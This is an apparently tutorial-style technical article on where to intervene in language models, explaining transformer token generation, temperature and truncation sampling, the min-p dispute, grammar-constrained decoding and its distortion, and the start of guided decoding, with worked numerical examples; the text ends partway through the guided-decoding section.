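# Where to intervene in language models: control at the output, in attention and in the weights

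## How a model produces a token, and the three places to change it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. People who build or use these models often want output that differs from the default, such as a politer tone, fewer invented facts, code that compiles, or a refusal when someone asks for help with a weapon.

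The easiest way to change a model's output is to reword the request. An engineer can also intervene in the model itself at three places: the probabilities from which the program draws each token; the attention computation, which sets how much each piece of earlier text counts; and the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. What an intervention can change, and what it damages, depends a good deal on where it acts, so it helps to see first how the network produces a single token.

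### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Suppose the text so far is "The soup is". The model first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors called embeddings. Each embedding had 512 numbers in the original transformer and has thousands in large models.

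The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An engineer can therefore add a vector from outside the model and expect later layers to use it.

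Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{ij} v_j$$

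Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The sum stops at $i$ because a token may not draw on later text. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. At the position of "is", a head might put most of its weight on "soup" and copy information about soup forward. Another matrix turns the average $o_i$ into the vector that the head adds to the stream.

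Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's work has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies. An intervention can target either part.

The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. In the original design it computes

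$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

that is, it expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers), sets the negative entries to zero, and shrinks it back. Later models vary the details. The pair of attention and feed-forward network then repeats, 96 times in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into the next-token distribution:

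$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "salty", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Their sum is 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against any other by 2.718. The same function produced the attention weights, so if a head had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, its attention weights would also be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

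The program now draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so over a thousand draws it would pick "hot" about 665 times. It appends the drawn token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

Recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step would be wasteful, so the program stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the text. For OPT-13B, a 2022 model, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts its size at 800 KB per token, or about 1.6 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) still identifies the cache as the main consumer of memory when a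 model handles long inputs.

### The three levels

What a machine keeps in memory while serving a model gives a first idea of how long an intervention lasts. Kwon and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data: the weights, which stay constant and are shared by all requests; the KV cache, which exists for one request; and the activations, intermediate vectors that disappear almost at once. The levels of control correspond fairly well to these three kinds.

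| Intervention | What it changes | Access it needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The logits, the next-token distribution, or the choice among finished outputs | The logits at each step; for finished outputs, only the texts | One draw, so the program repeats it at every step |
| Attention-level | How heads weigh earlier tokens, or what heads write | The internals of the running network | One step, or the rest of the request if it alters the KV cache |
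| Activation steering | The internal activations, by adding a fixed vector | The internals, at a chosen layer | As long as the program keeps adding the vector |
| Weight-level | The parameters | Permission to overwrite them; for training, also data and much more computation | Until someone restores the old parameters |

Changes at the output or in attention can affect more than the current token. An output-level intervention changes a single draw, but the drawn token goes back into the text. If it turns "hot" into "cold", every later token depends on a sentence about cold soup, even though the network is unchanged. An attention-level change usually lasts beyond its own step too, because it alters what the head adds to the stream. Later layers compute their keys and values from that stream, and those keys and values stay in the cache until the request ends. Only a weight-level change carries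 over to the next user without anyone reapplying it.

Activation steering falls between intervening in attention and editing the weights. It adds a vector to the model's activations while the model runs, and switching it off restores the original model. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the vector to the output of the attention layer. Mathematically, though, steering resembles a small edit to the parameters. Many steps in a transformer have the form $h' = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector $v$ with control strength $m$ gives $h' = Wh + (b + mv)$, which, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Steering Works*, is the same as changing the bias.

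Surveys of controllable text generation usually sort methods by when they act instead of where. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates the training stage (retraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning) from the inference stage, when the finished model runs (prompting, changes to hidden activations, interventions during decoding). This works well as a catalogue, but it can group unlike mechanisms. The survey lists both PPLM and FUDGE under decoding. PPLM, an early method, pushes the hidden activations with gradients from a classifier, while FUDGE leaves the network alone and reweights the token probabilities. Sorting by place separates the two methods, which need different access and can fail in different ways.

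### Reach, side effects and reliability

Comparing interventions requires at least three criteria. Reach is the range of behaviours, inputs and deployments over which an intervention takes effect. Side effects are unintended changes, such as lost fluency, relevance, knowledge or skill. Reliability is how consistently the intended effect appears across inputs, tasks and models. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria, which it calls generalization, specificity and reliability, along with practical ones such as cost and reversibility.

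The first measure of an intervention's reach is task success, the share of outputs that have the wanted property. This is preferably measured on inputs that weren't used to build the intervention, since a method that makes restaurant reviews positive may do nothing for film reviews. However, an output can have the wanted property and still be badly written. Liang and colleagues give the example of a reply about growing tomatoes that reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

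For this reason many studies also rate the text itself. AxBench, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), has a language model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether the requested concept appears, whether the answer fits the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any grade of zero makes the score zero.

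Perplexity is a cheaper check on fluency and needs no judge. A language model, usually one without the intervention, assigns a probability to each of the $N$ tokens in the text, and

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the perplexity would be about 4.1, roughly the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but not always better text, since a sentence repeated over and over becomes very predictable.

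KL divergence compares distributions instead of texts. For a changed distribution $P'$ and the base model's distribution $P$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_i p'_i \ln \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Raising the logit of "salty" from 0 to 1 changes the probabilities of "hot", "cold" and "salty" to 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, a divergence of 0.068. Forbidding "hot" leaves 0.731 for "cold" and 0.269 for "salty", a divergence of 1.094. Exchanging $P$ and $P'$ would make this second divergence infinite, because "hot" now has a probability of zero where the base model gave it 0.665. A large divergence does not prove damage, since any intervention that works has to change some distribution, so the measure is most informative on inputs where nothing should change.

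If making a model more cheerful also made it worse at arithmetic, none of these figures would show it. The usual test is to run the base and changed models on unrelated tasks and compare their scores.

Side effects grow with control strength, so testing at a single strength can make a method look better than it is. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered the instruction-following grade for every steering method they tried. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern using the model's own probabilities. For matched pairs of answers, one with the wanted property and one without, they calculated the model's preference for the first answer and its general ability to produce a valid answer, which they call utility. Utility was highest with almost no intervention and fell as the strength rose in either direction, for both weight changes and steering vectors. Their calculation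 assumes that this ability is the same for both answers in a pair, which is probably not quite true.

Finally, judging reliability requires looking at the spread of results as well as the average. A mean grade of 1 may come from answers that are all mediocre or from a method that works perfectly half the time, and the second may be worse for a safety measure. Researchers may also choose an intervention strength that happens to suit the test questions. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and reporting results on the other half, although each half had only five instructions per concept.

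### Why prompting is the baseline

A prompt influences the model through attention, without changing the weights or the sampling rule. Its tokens pass through the network like any others and leave keys and values in the cache, from which attention heads copy information. Adding an instruction such as "answer cheerfully" requires no training or access to the internals, and deleting it undoes the change. An intervention that requires more should achieve something a prompt cannot, and a study that compares it only with the unmodified model doesn't show whether it does.

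Prompting is a hard baseline to beat. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompts written by another language model averaged 0.894 on the scale from 0 to 2. The best fine-tuning method reached 0.741, LoRA (which trains a small addition to the weights) 0.615, and a simple steering vector 0.239. Prompting also gained most from the larger model, rising from about 0.7 to just under 1.1. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, but prompts should become harder to beat as models get better at following instructions.

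More recent work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, but LoRA had scored below prompting, so the method still doesn't beat prompting. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) claim in *Beyond Steering Vector* that their method does. It replaces the fixed vector with a learned, multi-step shift that differs from token to token, and it scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.113 on the larger. If these runs are comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, the method's lead over prompting is wide on the smaller model and slim on the larger.

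Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing, the order of examples and the length of the context as weaknesses of prompts. A prompt also gives no guarantee. The instruction "never write the word hot" lowers the probability of "hot" without making it zero, and a hostile user can write text that works against the instruction. A fair comparison therefore uses a well-written prompt and includes inputs on which prompts tend to fail.

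## Reshaping and restricting the choice of the next token

The program that draws the tokens can rule a word out completely, which a prompt cannot do. Before each draw, it can rescale the logits or set any token's probability to zero. Some of these changes only make the output more or less varied. Others guarantee that the output has a certain form, such as a valid database query, but they can also distort the relative probabilities of the valid outputs.

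### Temperature and truncation

Temperature is a number $T$ by which the program divides every logit before applying the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the soup example, "hot", "cold" and "salty" had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.598, 7.389 and 1, so the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A temperature of 2 flattens the original probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the top token. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and at any setting above zero every token remains possible.

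Truncation removes the unlikely tokens altogether. The program keeps a set $S$ of tokens, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

The common methods differ only in how they choose $S$.

| Method | Tokens it keeps | Example setting | "hot", "cold", "salty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable | $k = 2$ | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |
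| Nucleus (top-p) | The smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ | $p = 0.6$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Min-p | Those with $p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top token's probability | $p_{\text{base}} = 0.2$ | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every position, which works badly at some of them. After "My name is", hundreds of tokens make sense, while after "the United States of" only one or two do. Nucleus sampling and min-p both vary the number of tokens they keep with the shape of the distribution.

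### Dull and looping text

Searching for the most probable text instead of sampling at random works badly for open-ended writing, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents in passages of up to 200 tokens, and counted how many passages ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% did. With beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once (here 16) and keeps the most probable, 28.94% did. The figure for human text was 0.28%. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability the model gave to another, so loops tended to continue.

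Human text was also far less predictable than the model's most probable output. Measured with GPT-2 itself, human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and greedy text only 1.50. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this may be because people avoid stating the obvious.

Sampling from the unmodified distribution had the opposite fault, producing text that had a perplexity of 22.73 and was often incoherent. Tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are each unlikely, but their combined probability is large enough to matter. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 2% at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about four of them, and each one affects the tokens generated after it.

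Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ came close to human text on both measures, with a perplexity of 13.13 and loops in 0.36% of passages. It also scored best, at 0.97, on a measure that uses human ratings and the model's probabilities to assess how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. Top-k scored 0.94 with $k = 640$ but 0.19 with $k = 40$, so nucleus sampling was only slightly better than top-k with a well-chosen $k$. The published scores for truncated sampling were computed after mixing a tenth of the original distribution back in, because truncated text had scored close to zero without it.

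Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. The figures on looping come from free continuation by an old model that was not trained to follow instructions. In translation, where the source text narrows the options, beam search caused much less trouble. Other remedies include a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text.

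### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p mainly for high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1 but only 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, nucleus sampling keeps many alternatives and raises "light" to only 38.2%, while min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9%.

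The contrast appears only if the program applies the temperature before truncating. If it truncated first, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ would keep only "light" in this example, whatever the temperature.

The main benchmark results came from Mistral 7B, a small open model. They are the percentages of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

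| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.02 | 29.18 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 25.00 | 25.89 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 24.78 | 28.13 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 6.47 | 26.34 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.46 | 24.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy as the temperature rises. However, GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the GPQA scores probably reflect whether the model still gives a readable answer more than how well it reasons. On GSM8K, nucleus sampling at the lowest temperature has the best score in the table.

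Nguyen and colleagues also ran a human study in which participants rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. 54 of the 70 responses passed the attention checks. The study covered three temperatures, each with a "low" and a "high" diversity setting, and the researchers reported that min-p consistently scored higher than nucleus sampling.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original paper had left out a third of the collected scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all conditions into one statistical test, including a low-diversity condition in which nucleus sampling ran with $p = 0.1$, which left it almost no choice. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity data, comparing min-p with each rival on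 both ratings at each temperature. Min-p scored significantly higher in five. After correction for multiple testing, only its lead in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. At temperature 1, the quality ratings were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for nucleus sampling.

They also repeated the GSM8K test on a much larger scale, with nine models, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six settings for each truncation method. A method can look better simply because it was tested with more settings, so they compared the best score each method reached with an equal number of randomly chosen settings. Min-p was then largely indistinguishable from the others, although it scored higher on two models in a rerun with a different prompt format. Nguyen and colleagues had also claimed that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but they withdrew the number, which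 came from a text search with many false matches.

The revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* includes the missing scores but keeps its conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at fixed temperatures reflects how people use them, and they cite a second human study with different settings and a new rating guide. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the other methods in that study only under conditions where it was rated lower than at other settings.

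The two sides are partly answering different questions. Min-p is a sensible choice for someone who needs a temperature of 2, but the evidence doesn't show that it produces better text than the older methods when the temperature can be chosen freely. In that case, careful tuning probably matters more than the choice of method.

### Constrained decoding

Sampling settings can't make a model produce valid computer code or a correctly filled-in form. Constrained decoding can. The user supplies a grammar, that is, a set of rules for which strings are valid, or a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the values each may take. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which the program repeats for every token:

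1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid text.
2. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking.
3. It adds up the remaining probabilities and divides each by this sum, $Z$, so that they again add up to 1.
4. It draws a token by whatever sampling method the user prefers and adds it to the text.

Suppose a restaurant's software accepts only "hot" or "cold" as the way to serve each soup. The mask removes "salty", leaving $Z = 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910$, and the new probabilities are 0.731 for "hot" and 0.269 for "cold". The KL divergence from the base distribution is $-\ln Z$, here 0.094. Forbidding "hot" instead leaves $Z = 0.335$ and gives a much larger divergence, the 1.094 found in the previous section. A low $Z$ means that the constraint makes the output distribution very different from the model's own.

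The procedure guarantees that the output has the right form, as long as the parser is exact and the program lets the text run to its end, but not that the content is true or sensible. A record that lists gazpacho as "hot" is still valid. If the schema has no value for "unknown", the model has to pick one of the permitted values even when the menu doesn't mention the temperature. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measured how much enforcing form alone helps when a model turns questions into database queries. A grammar that allowed only valid queries raised the share that returned the right result from 53.1% to 55.9%. The method also works only for properties that a parser can check. A parser can't check politeness, for example, so controlling it calls for guided decoding, in which a second model scores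 the candidates.

The effect of a constraint also depends on how well it fits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) compares the strings a constraint permits with the strings the task calls for. Where the two matched well, the constraint helped the small model Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, probably because a larger model makes fewer formal errors for a mask to prevent.

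The symbols in a grammar do not always match the tokens in a model's vocabulary. For example, a grammar might treat a quotation mark and a colon as two symbols, while the model normally writes both as a single token. A mask that permits only one symbol at a time then forces the model to write them as two tokens, a sequence that was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes a method that lets a token span several grammar symbols.

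Speed used to be another objection, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and a naive program checks every token at every step. For ordinary grammars, software can do much of this work in advance. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that their method prepares a grammar 17.71 times faster than existing approaches without slowing generation. Arbitrary checks, such as running a simulation, can't be prepared this way.

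### How masking distorts the choice

A mask can also change which valid text the model writes. Suppose a model chooses its first token from A, with probability 0.9, and B, with probability 0.1. Without a mask, text that starts with A is valid 1% of the time, and text that starts with B is valid 90% of the time.

Imagine letting the model write freely and throwing away all invalid texts. Valid texts that start with A have a total probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and those that start with B have $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Among the valid texts, the share starting with A is

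$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.09} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9%. Masking gives a very different result. Some valid text starts with A and some with B, so the parser permits both tokens and their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The program therefore picks A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces the model through continuations that it considered very unlikely.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, state the problem in general form. To draw from the model's own distribution over valid texts, the program should weight each token by the chance that a free continuation from there would end up valid:

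$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \cdot c(w_{\le i})$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for the token $w_i$ given the earlier tokens, and $c$ is the chance of a valid ending. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever a valid ending is possible, however improbable, so both 0.01 and 0.9 become 1 in the example. Calculating $c$ exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which isn't feasible for a neural network.

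Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any string of five digits that starts with 1. With the grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

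*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar to quantify the distortion for a model that assigns every string equal probability. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear in 1 of 17 draws on average, but with masking it appears in 1 of 2.

These grammars are artificial, but similar problems arise in ordinary text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

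### Repairs and what they cost

A successful repair preserves the relative probabilities of valid texts. As *AdapTrack* (2025) formalises it, if one valid text is three times as likely as another under the base model, it should also be three times as likely under the constrained model. The simplest method that achieves this is rejection sampling, which generates whole texts without a mask until one is valid. It is exact, but takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, where $Z$ is now the probability that a whole text is valid. In the example with A and B, that is $1/0.099$, or about ten attempts. A long text with a strict grammar could take millions.

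Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and uses its own samples to improve its estimates of $c$. After each sample, it lowers the estimates to account for the probability that the mask removed. Suppose the first sample starts with A, and the next token determines whether the text is valid. The mask removes 99% of the probability after A, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of $c$ for A from 1 to 0.01. The weights for the next sample are 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, which gives A a probability of 8.3%. Once the algorithm has also sampled B, the probability of A becomes the correct 9.1%. Real grammars allow an enormous number of possible beginnings, so the estimates improve slowly. Because the first sample uses ordinary masking, someone who needs only one output gains nothing from ASAp.

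ASAp's early samples are still distorted, because each comes from masked generation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) produces exact samples from the start by going back to rejection sampling and recording invalid beginnings so that the program doesn't try them again.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method generates several partial texts side by side. In the version by Loula and colleagues, the program repeatedly extends each text by a masked token, multiplies the text's weight by that step's $Z$, and draws a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy texts with high weights and drop those with low ones. With 1,000 texts in the example, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. At the next token, the mask leaves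 1% of the probability after A and 90% after B, so the total weights are about 9 and 90. Texts starting with A now hold $9/99$ of the weight, which is the correct 9.1%.

A thousand copies would take a lot of compute, and Loula and colleagues used ten, which only approximate the target distribution. The approximation improves with more copies, but the number needed for a good one can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the masked one.

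The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing unfinished code. On database queries, the grammar alone scored 55.9%, reweighting raised this to 59.7%, and the full method with an extra check of column names reached 62.0%. On a task that required stating a planning goal in a formal language, the corresponding scores were 8.6%, 8.3% and 41.9%. Nearly all of that gain came from simulating the plan and from redistributing computation among the copies. Loula and colleagues call the gains from correcting the distortion modest. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, in addition to the computation needed to run ten copies.

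Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, from Lipkin and colleagues, avoids checking the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token from the unmodified distribution and checks only that token. If the token is illegal, the program removes it and draws again. The process usually takes two or three checks, and the accepted token has exactly the distribution that full masking would give.

Sequential Monte Carlo also needs $Z$, which the program no longer knows because it hasn't checked every token. It therefore continues drawing until it finds a second legal token, and estimates

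$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds. With "salty" forbidden, the estimate is 1 if neither round draws it, 0.5 if only the second does, and 0.455 if the first does. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these average exactly 0.910, the true value.

Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. In the table, "masked" means one text drawn from the masked distribution with the faster sampler, and "corrected" means sequential Monte Carlo with five copies. Scores are percentages of correct outputs, except for molecules, which are scored on how drug-like they are. Times are in seconds per example.

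| Task | Base model | Masked | Corrected | Time, masked | Time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| JSON records | 68.3 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 52.8 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

On text patterns, checking the whole vocabulary took 6.91 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as the new sampler, with the same accuracy. The correction helped on three tasks and made no difference on the other two, where the checker permits a token only if a valid ending can follow it. Masking did not guarantee valid JSON. Only 78.1% of masked records were valid, because the checker could detect some violations only once the record was complete.

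A much simpler method, generating ten complete texts without a mask and discarding the invalid ones, scored 60.0% on the database queries in 2.76 seconds. It was almost as accurate as the corrected method and took about half the time. On planning goals it scored only 20.5%, because the base model so rarely produced anything valid. The more elaborate repairs are worth the extra time mainly when valid outputs are rare and the checker can't detect problems early.

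Another approach adapts the model to the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model by reinforcement learning with the mask on and rewards it for finishing its outputs, so it learns to avoid beginnings that don't lead to a complete output. The method therefore intervenes in the weights as well as at the output.

### Whether a required format hurts reasoning

If masking pushes a model into unlikely text, it might also make its answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML and found significantly worse reasoning in the restricted formats, with generally larger declines for stricter ones. One plausible reason is that a rigid format can make the model answer before it has written out any of the steps, as happens when the first field of a record is "answer".

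Later work suggests that this loss is avoidable. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) summarises a 2025 method called CRANE, which adds grammar rules that let the model reason freely before the structured part. This preserved the model's reasoning while keeping the output valid.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, across ten models and four formats. Most open-weight models lost accuracy when the prompt merely asked for structured output, and enforcing the format with a mask added little further loss. Describing the schema in more detail or giving examples didn't eliminate the loss. Letting the model reason first recovered most of it, either in a separate free-form answer that the model then converted or in extended thinking before the reply. Recent closed-weight models lost almost nothing.

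The original finding was therefore probably right about many models of its time, but it doesn't show that constrained decoding damages reasoning in general. A model that hasn't learned to reason and format at the same time does worse when it has to do both, and removing the mask wouldn't help much. For an open-weight model, it is safer to let the model work out the answer in free text and apply the grammar only to the final record.

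### Who can change these settings

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can use every method in this section, but customers of a hosted model can use only those the provider's interface supports. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that services such as OpenAI's didn't reveal the full next-token distribution, so customers couldn't apply their own mask.

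A provider can still offer control without revealing the distribution. The customer sends a temperature or a schema, and the provider's program rescales the distribution or masks tokens. The provider decides which settings exist and what values they may take, and a new model may not accept the old one's settings. Developers whose application depends on a particular temperature therefore need to check the documentation of the exact model they use. Generating several answers and discarding the invalid ones requires only the finished texts and a program that can check them.

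## Pushing the output towards a chosen property

A parser can't check properties such as politeness, so the program has to estimate whether the text will have them. Guided decoding multiplies each token's probability by a factor that increases with the estimated chance that the token will lead to text with the wanted property. Most candidate tokens remain possible, so the method makes the property more common but doesn't guarantee it.

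### From Bayes' rule to a change in the logits

Let $a$ stand for the property, for example "the finished text is polite". The program should draw the next token from the base model's distribution over texts that have this property. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})}{P(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1. The base model supplies the first factor in the numerator. The second, the probability that the text will have the property if it continues with this token, has to come from somewhere else. Most methods also raise it to a power $\omega$, the control strength:

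$$P'(x_i) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})^{\omega}$$

A strength of 0 leaves the base model unchanged, 1 applies Bayes' rule, and higher values exaggerate the property. The correction for masking in the previous section has the same form, with "the text is valid" as the property.

Suppose a restaurant wants soup descriptions that suit a summer menu. An estimator gives a description a 20% chance of suiting the menu if it continues with "hot", 80% with "cold" and 40% with "salty". At a strength of 1, the probabilities of these three words change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.365, 0.537 and 0.099. At a strength of 2, they become 0.135, 0.792 and 0.073.

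Multiplying a probability by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to the logit, so every method of this kind can be described as adding to the logits. The simplest method adds a constant to the logits of selected tokens. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "cold" changes the logits to 2, 2.5 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. The odds of "cold" against any other token rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.272, compared with 0.094 for forbidding "salty" and 1.094 for forbidding "hot".

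### Three ways to estimate the factor

Checking every possible next token with a classifier would take tens of thousands of runs for each token generated. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 avoid this in different ways.

*GeDi* (2020) uses a small language model that has learned to write text with a given label, such as "positive" or "negative". The program runs this model twice at each step, once with each label, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into the factor:

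$$P(a \mid x_{\le i}) = \frac{P(a)\prod_{j \le i} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a)}{\sum_{a'} P(a')\prod_{j \le i} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a')}$$

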